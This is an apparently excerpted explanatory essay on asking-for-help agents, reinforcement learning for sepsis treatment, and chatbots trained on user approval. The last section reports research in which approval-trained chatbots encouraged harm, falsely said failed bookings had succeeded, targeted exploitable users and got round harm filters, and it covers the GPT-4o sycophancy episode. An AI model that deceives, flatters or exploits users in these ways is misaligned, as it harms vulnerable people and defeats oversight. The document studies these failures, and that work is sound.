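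The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bounds on the average regret and on the share of steps where the agent asks for help both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this factor is about 3% when n is 1 but 53% when n is 10. Reaching 10% with n = 10 would take 10^22 steps. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, but they suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce how often the agent asks for help.

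### Sane advisers and pessimistic agents

Kosoy's earlier solution, delegative reinforcement learning, lets the agent hand over single actions to an adviser. In the example with two worlds, the agent needs to do this only once, because if the adviser never enters traps, the action the adviser takes must be the safe one.

In larger problems, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It samples one according to its current probability and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. If at least one remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take the agent's next action, the agent delegates to the adviser instead. The adviser must be "sane", which means that it never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking a best action. Even if the adviser is otherwise mediocre, the agent will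 learn to act almost optimally, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent does nearly as well as its mentor.

But Kosoy's regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses this is a factor of 1,000, and the bound is uninformative unless the agent plans over about a trillion steps, even ignoring the other factors. The method also requires a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every state.

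*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with an infinite list of possible worlds. The agent selects the worlds it considers most probable until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It asks a mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst case of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking.

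With a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody thought to describe that event. Suppose the event is an explosion. Among the possible worlds is one that is identical to the real one except that an explosion ends all reward forever. Until something explodes, no evidence can count against this world relative to the real one. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering it, the worst case for any plan that would cause an explosion is zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks. The chance that it ever causes the first explosion is at most

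(1 − β) / prior probability of that world

If the prior probability is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. The agent is just as reluctant to cause good unprecedented events, unless the mentor causes them first. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of worlds.

### Who answers, and how quickly?

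All these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor who makes a fatal mistake on average once in 10,000 rounds has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and so does an agent that matches the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. If a backup driver needs three seconds to take over a car moving at 30 metres per second, the car must detect the danger from at least 90 metres away.

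Asking a mentor to watch for danger is riskier than asking for a demonstration. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might never cause a complicated disaster by accident, yet still fail to recognise that an agent's actions are leading to one.

### Agents that ask too late

The agent also has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. The 2025 algorithm relies on a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which no current method can provide. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability on CoinRun, where agents had learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. The agent could ask for help from another agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved. Asking when it was unsure which action to take helped it collect more coins, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall,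 when it had already missed the coin.

A detector for unusual observations worked better, but no better than asking at random. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin, so the agent couldn't detect that the coin had moved. A version trained on the new levels and given the raw image learned to ask when a coin was in view.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control to an expert in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. Both studies measured average reward over many separate runs. Where one action is fatal, an agent that asks at random half the time would face that choice alone half the time. The experts were also programs, which are always available and never get tired.

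Language model agents can follow explicit instructions about when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 risky tasks with simulated tools. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and dangerous, so the study doesn't show how much useful work the same instruction would prevent in ordinary tasks.

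*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other or ask for clarification. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a flight before finding that they couldn't book another.

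Newer models are much more careful than earlier ones when they have evidence that a request is ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, and two reservations match. When the search showed one of them and reported a total of two, 36 earlier models went ahead in 54% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never did. But when the search returned one reservation with no sign of another, these three models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

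A more cautious model wouldn't solve this. Zhao and colleagues proved that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. It can ask every time or never, but it can't ask only when there is danger. An agent facing Kosoy's two worlds has much the same problem. The remedy is to change what the agent can see. In a customer-service test with two customers who shared a name and postcode, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the search returned the other customer first. When the search tool also checked the street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

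Looking before acting isn't always safe either. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested agents in puzzles where they could travel back in time once to change something, but couldn't change any fact they had already read. Four of the five models each spent between a quarter and three quarters of episodes making the same mistake, which was to read the record that ruled out the change they needed. A general reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes in three of the models, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. Nothing helped the fourth, GPT-4o-mini.

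## How reliable are treatment recommendations learned from hospital records?

An agent that can't safely experiment on patients can learn from records of how doctors treated them. Researchers have tried this most often for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to keep blood flowing to the organs. Too little treatment can lead to organ failure, but too much fluid can fill the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so similar patients receive different doses, and an agent can compare the results.

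### The AI Clinician

The best-known agent of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American hospital. They described each patient with 48 measurements every four hours, and a program sorted these descriptions into 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The agent received a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The program estimated the transition probabilities from the records and computed the best policy for those estimates.

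The researchers repeated this with 500 different groupings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, where the reward had to be survival to the end of the hospital stay. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the agent's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment, out of a maximum of 100. On average, the agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Patients whose doses were close to the agent's recommendations were the least likely to die.

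No doctor had followed the agent's advice, so all of these results depend on how well old records can predict the effects of a new policy.

### Survival or the numbers on the monitor?

Survival matters to patients, but it is a poor signal to learn from. A single reward at the end of a stay doesn't show which of a dozen or more decisions helped. Survival also depends on how sick the patient was, so patients may survive bad treatment or die despite the best care. The reward also doesn't reflect how long recovery takes.

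Many designers therefore reward improvement during treatment, often using the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. This gives feedback after every decision, but the score is partly calculated from the treatment itself. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the heart and circulation component depends on the vasopressor dose. A doctor who raises the dose to rescue a patient can make the score worse, and an agent can improve it by withholding the drug.

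In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and Celi's team defended their choice of survival as the objective. They cited trials suggesting that treatment aimed at improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can reduce survival.

Potential-based shaping could in principle give early feedback without changing which policy is best. But Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that earlier sepsis rewards based on clinical scores or predicted mortality did not have the form this guarantee requires.

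The same is true of a reward that Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) tested in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Their agent received +1 for survival and −1 for death, plus a reward for each fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. Suppose two patients arrive with a predicted risk of 40% and both survive. If the last estimate before discharge is 10% for one and 30% for the other, the extra rewards add up to 0.3 and 0.1. Proper shaping would cancel this difference at the final step. This reward doesn't, so the agent also learns to lower the predicted risk, even when that makes no difference to survival.

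Adding this reward reduced the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours, with the same patients and learning method. The share of doctors' decisions that the agent rated significantly worse than its own also fell, from 69.9% to 64.0%.

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) let a program adjust the weights of several indicators while it learned from how doctors treated patients. They warn that the indicators in current guidelines reflect known practice, which may be far from the best, and that short-term improvement does not necessarily mean a patient will survive.

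A more recent method, medR, asks a language model to write the reward function. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe a health score, Φ, based on measurements such as blood pressure and lactate, which counts old measurements less. The reward at each step is

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × cost of the doses

Ignoring discounting, the changes in the score over a stay add up to the final score minus the starting score. The score also shrinks with time, so the agent earns the most reward by reaching good measurements early and with little medication. The reward has no term for survival, but the language model was given each measurement's correlation with death when it picked the measurements and wrote candidate functions. Survival also helped the researchers choose among those functions.

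The study compared medR with standard rewards on the records of 7,501 sepsis patients. In the table, agreement is how often the agent chose the same doses of both treatments as doctors did for patients who survived.

| Reward used in training | Agreement with doctors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' own treatment) | – | −54.5 |
| Survival only | 25.4% | −45.3 |
| SOFA score only | 27.5% | −13.1 |
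| Survival and intermediate measures | 27.5% | −17.7 |
| medR, best version | 27.7% | −12.4 |

The paper reports medR's value as 77.3% better than the doctors', but this doesn't mean 77.3% fewer deaths. The researchers scored every policy with rewards written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the table shows which policy best fits those criteria for good treatment. An agent trained only on survival would be expected to fit them less well. The difference between medR and the SOFA reward is also within the margin of error. The results show more clearly that the standard rewards tended to produce higher doses than medR, which penalizes them.

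### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Estimating the value of one policy from records of another is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance sampling, which can correct for a simulator that shows icy roads too often. Here it gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

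probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that doctors take it

If the new policy always picks the same action in a given situation, a single mismatch with the doctors' choices makes a stay's weight zero. If doctors choose the policy's action half the time, they will match it throughout a stay of 13 decisions about once in 8,000 stays.

The few patients who remain can have very unequal weights. Suppose two patients' treatment matched the policy throughout. Doctors choose the first patient's course of treatment 1% of the time and the second's 50% of the time, so the weights are 100 and 2. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides the weighted sum of the rewards by the total weight. If survival earns a reward of 100 and death −100, and the first patient survived while the second died, the estimated value is (100 × 100 − 2 × 100)/102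 ≈ 96. If the outcomes were reversed, it would be about −96.

Estimates of how well an agent's recommendations would work are most reliable when the agent recommends what doctors already do, but following those recommendations would not change patients' treatment. The more often the agent departs from doctors' practice, the fewer patients in the records were treated as it recommends, so there is less evidence for judging whether it is right.

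Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's creators, measured this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar agent for sepsis and tested it on 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays lasted about four decisions, compared with 13 for a typical patient. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

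One estimator ranked never treating anybody above all the other policies. Only patients who had received neither treatment had care that matched that policy, and they were the least sick.

Another approach is to build a model of how patients respond and simulate the new policy. This uses all the data, but Gottesman and colleagues found that its estimates were far too optimistic. With their discount factor and a typical length of stay, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50, but their model estimated the new policy's value at 70.

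### Critics and replies

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) argued that the never-treating problem also applies to the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues replied that it doesn't, because an agent biased towards untreated patients would recommend no drugs, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice may still have been atypical.

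They also replied that the agent avoids rare actions. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. That is some evidence about a single decision, but if doctors took each recommended action 5% of the time, they would take five in a row in about one in three million stays.

To support their model, they used it to simulate the doctors' policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This tests the model well where data are plentiful, but the agent's policy would often take patients into states where data are scarce.

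The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the agent's advice is weaker evidence for that advice than it appears. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own agent, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises as doses move further from those of almost any policy that mostly recommends low doses. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports a similar result for a newer agent, tested on the records of nearly 11,000 patients. An analysis like this needs to separate the effect of following the advice from the effect of how sick the patients were.

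The same confusion can affect what an agent learns. Suppose the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. If 100 severely ill patients receive aggressive treatment and half die, the average reward is 0. If two patients in the same state receive little treatment and both survive, little treatment appears worth 100. Those two may have been healthier in ways the state doesn't record. Gottesman and colleagues saw agents recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, and Liu and colleagues found a general bias against aggressive treatment. Liu's team reduced the mixing of healthier and sicker patients by grouping patients according to features related to their treatment and outcomes.

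Grouping can't help with facts that nobody recorded. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give the example of unmeasured fluid loss. An agent that relies on the records could recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

Small technical choices also affect the recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

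### Four hazards

Experts can identify decisions that are probably dangerous even without knowing the best treatment. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four such hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* and compared the AI Clinician with doctors at 984,269 recorded decision points.

| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Doctors' unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
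| Very low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure, but maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe decisions than doctors made for three of the hazards. The difference for the third hazard listed in the table was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every unsafe decision. In total, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929.

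That is 12% fewer than the doctors, but most of the unsafe recommendations remained. Survival is worth 200 points more than death. Ignoring discounting, the agent will therefore accept a 30-point penalty for any action that it estimates will raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. Where there is little data, that estimate could easily be wrong by that much. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that designers shouldn't express strict clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because an agent can accept the penalty in exchange for a higher expected reward. Removing the forbidden actions would prevent this, but some of these decisions may have been right. For example, doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage.

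Festor and colleagues conclude that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, because the estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for doctors. On the AI Clinician's original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived and 0 that half of them died. About one in five actually died, so these values are not credible forecasts of survival. The list of four hazards also omits others, such as giving a lot of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

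### Tests with doctors and patients

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have shown that a reinforcement learning agent for sepsis improves patients' survival. Find Trial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study of the AI Clinician that planned to enrol 15 participants. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a later study of 64 participants that would run the system in real time in intensive care units to prepare for a large randomised trial. That study is listed as "not yet recruiting". Prospective evaluations are scarce in the wider field, according to Zhao's September 2026 review.

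*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how doctors use such advice, although it involved written cases and a system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The system finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients, it did better than doctors overall, but had no advantage for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems or for those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

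The researchers then gave 228 American intensive care doctors up to six complex cases based on real patients. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Doctors without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Doctors who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the advice, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

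Doctors moved towards the program's exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they also often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as accepting the fluid but changing the vasopressor, and these choices were much better than those further from the advice. A policy's quality alone is therefore a poor guide to what happens when doctors use it. When doctors were given a list of treatments to avoid, only 42.9% of their choices were top-rated.

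### What a recommendation should disclose

Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for a doctor who receives a learned treatment recommendation. A doctor who works out the best treatment independently gains almost nothing from the recommendation, but accepting it without question means giving up control. The doctor could judge the recommendation faster if it came with the evidence behind it.

Zhao proposes an "evidence card" that lists every part of the reward, who chose it, and how the policy changes when its weights change. For a fluid dose, the card could simply state that the agent maximises 90-day survival and would recommend 70 millilitres less if it were also rewarded for lowering predicted risk. Zhao argues that if a small change in the reward leads to very different treatment, the study has found a problem with its objective rather than a best policy.

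The card should also report how much data supports the advice. The program in Sivaraman's experiment divides 100 similar moments among twelve treatments, or about eight per treatment. If eight patients received one treatment and all survived, its true death rate could still be as high as 31% (with 95% confidence), which a doctor who saw only "lowest mortality" would not know. Zhao also recommends reporting the share of decisions for which the records give no reliable support, and whether anyone has tested the system on patients.

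When the records provide too little support for a recommendation, the system should decline to make one or ask for more information. Liu and colleagues' display comes close to this by marking each dose as accepted, rejected or unobserved, so a dose that nobody tried doesn't look like one that failed. An agent that abstains will mostly recommend treatments that doctors already use. Gottesman and colleagues consider this a reasonable aim when working with existing records, which can be used to identify small changes to current practice worth exploring further.

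## What happens when an adviser is trained on its users' approval?

A chatbot that advises someone about a quarrel, a symptom or a gambling habit rarely receives information about what happened next. But its developer can easily collect signs of the user's approval, such as a thumbs-up under a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why developers would want to train on this signal: it is free, it fits their commercial interest in satisfied users, and it could help a chatbot adapt to each person.

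Approval is a poor reward for advice because users give it before they know the consequences. This is true even of users who can see everything the chatbot did, unlike the raters who saw only a log. Users may also be mistaken about the subject of their question. Someone who wrongly believes they can stop taking a medicine will probably prefer to be told they're right.

Training on approval therefore encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or validating their plans when criticism would help them more.

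### A small gain in approval

Here is an invented example. Suppose 2% of an adviser's users are considering something dangerous and want to hear that they should go ahead. Their average approval is 0.95 if the adviser validates the plan and 0.40 if it pushes back. Pushing back lowers average approval across all users by only

0.02 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.011

Validating the plan causes a harm of 50 units in one case in ten, where one unit is worth as much as a full point of approval. The average cost across all users is

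0.02 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.1

Validation does about nine times as much harm as it gains in approval, but training on approval still favours it because the reward does not include the harm. If only 0.2% of users were at risk, the gain and the harm would both be ten times smaller, so the harm would still be about nine times the gain. The harm would also be harder to detect, since detecting rare harms requires large samples.

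An adviser that treated everyone alike might still push back. Suppose the other 98% of users give honest replies an average approval of 0.90 and validation only 0.60. Validating everyone would lower average approval by about 0.28. But if the adviser can identify a group in which more than 35% of people are at risk, it gains approval by validating that group and staying honest with everyone else. Training can find such a policy more easily when the adviser can infer more about its users.

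### Four kinds of simulated conversation

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already been through safety training, and used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users describe a harmful temptation, such as drinking or theft, and approve if the chatbot encourages them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool fails. Users can't see the error and tend to disapprove if the chatbot mentions it.
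- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience and may rate the chatbot's later replies more highly.
- In political conversations, users reveal their opinions and approve of agreement.

Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the program imitated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by labeling the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't require people to compare two replies to the same message. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

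Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, drug use and theft. When a pharmacist was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for gambling, it said this was more like a temporary loan. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their trips. The advice chatbot left out the risks of what users were considering. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this training.

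Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Each user had a short profile, and the profiles of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot learned to target exploitable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In one version, half the users were exploitable and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another version, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by talking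 to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply. The model can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

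They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in a fourth version they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though it was given the failed booking and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. In the therapy task, filtering removed most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

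General tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed after training, and when only 2% of therapy users were exploitable, they showed no difference. With that share of at-risk users, a chatbot that failed all of them and nobody else would pass 98% of tests on a representative sample. Adding safety examples to the therapy training improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour.

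When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

Because the users were simulated, these experiments can't show how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers set the conditions that led users to rate harmful replies highly, and they acknowledge that some were unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and harmful choices led to higher ratings later. They didn't measure how many real people reward harmful advice. The experiments do show that if a small group rewards it, a fairly simple training method can teach a model to identify that group, even when the model starts out safe. Testing this on real users would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might harm them. Williams and colleagues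 cite a study of lower-stakes tasks with real annotators, in which RLHF taught models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

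OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update that went wrong added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

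A small change in the weight given to approval can change which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0, while users' approval scores them 0.40 and 0.95, as in the invented example. If approval makes up 60% of the total reward, the honest reply gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.57, so training favours honesty. At 70%, they get 0.58 and 0.67, so training favours flattery.

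Before its release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial could not have corrected the fault in the reward, because it measured whether people liked the replies, much as the reward did.

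OpenAI's explanation is the best available account of these events, but it is an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

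### What flattery does to people

Controlled experiments have since tested whether flattering advice affects the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common such advice was. Overall, the 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

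In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who got the endorsing chatbot felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its replies as better and were more likely to want to use it again. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, telling people the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

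These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They also had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the endorsement and how much from the criticism.

An adviser's flattery doesn't always affect its users' opinions or work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four advisers by varying GPT-5.4-mini's instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%. People who talked to the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the four versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions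 on policy questions, or in the quality of emails they wrote with the adviser's feedback.

On these tasks, making the adviser more accurate lowered approval, but the versions that were more flattering than the ordinary one were no more popular. Each experiment divided about 200 participants among four advisers, so it could have missed modest effects.

Users can also approve of conversations that don't benefit them later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI over several weeks. They consistently felt good during the conversations, but the researchers found no increase in their intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives. Ratings taken at the end of each conversation would not have shown this lack of improvement.

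### Users in crisis

The users whom bad advice could harm most are a small share of the total, but there are many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many weekly users showed signs of three problems and compared a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models on difficult conversations.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
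|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to measure. From these figures, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Many of them may want honest help rather than validation, so the figures don't show how many would reward harmful advice. But because these conversations are rare, a rating averaged over all users would reveal little about people in crisis.

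### Health advice

An adviser's knowledge may also fail to reach the person who needs it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

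Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026).

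The study didn't test training on users' approval, and newer models have replaced the three it used. But such training would be a poor way to correct these failures. Someone who leaves out an important symptom doesn't know the reply is wrong, and may approve of it because it is clear and kind.

Approval is also a poor guide to how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people on this. According to the paper, underestimating an emergency can be fatal, while overestimating one mainly leads to unnecessary use of health services. Users could easily rate the more dangerous error higher. Someone wrongly told to stay at home may feel relieved and give a thumbs-up, while someone sent to hospital unnecessarily may give a thumbs-down because they lost an evening. The paper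 also cites earlier work in which language models recommended less urgent care when a patient's family or friends had played down the symptoms.

### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to ask for feedback later, when the user knows how things turned out. In the invented example, validation gains 0.55 points of approval per at-risk user and does an average of 5 units of harm. Training would favour pushing back only if the later feedback recorded more than 11% of that harm, because 0.11 × 5 = 0.55. The users who were harmed most might also be the least likely to answer, which would reduce the share recorded.

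Feedback collected weeks later also doesn't show which reply contributed to the outcome, as with survival after sepsis. By then, the adviser may have changed the user's views, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Cheng and colleagues recommend training for long-term outcomes rather than immediate satisfaction, but their experiments measured the effects of flattery, not of this remedy.

### Standards written by experts

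More direct evidence supports the use of expert judgement. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies for OpenAI, rated the chatbot's answers or advised on the company's approach. OpenAI estimates that in real conversations about the three problems in the table, the new GPT-5's replies fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often.

This is good evidence that a developer can train a chatbot to follow standards that don't depend on users' approval. It is weaker evidence that users are better off, because the company measured replies, not what happened to people afterwards. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so the standard depends partly on which clinicians the company asks.

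The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled poorly. If some of those failures were due to chance, a model that was no better would still score higher on them. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but their result isn't directly comparable because their comparison used GPT-4o as the earlier model.

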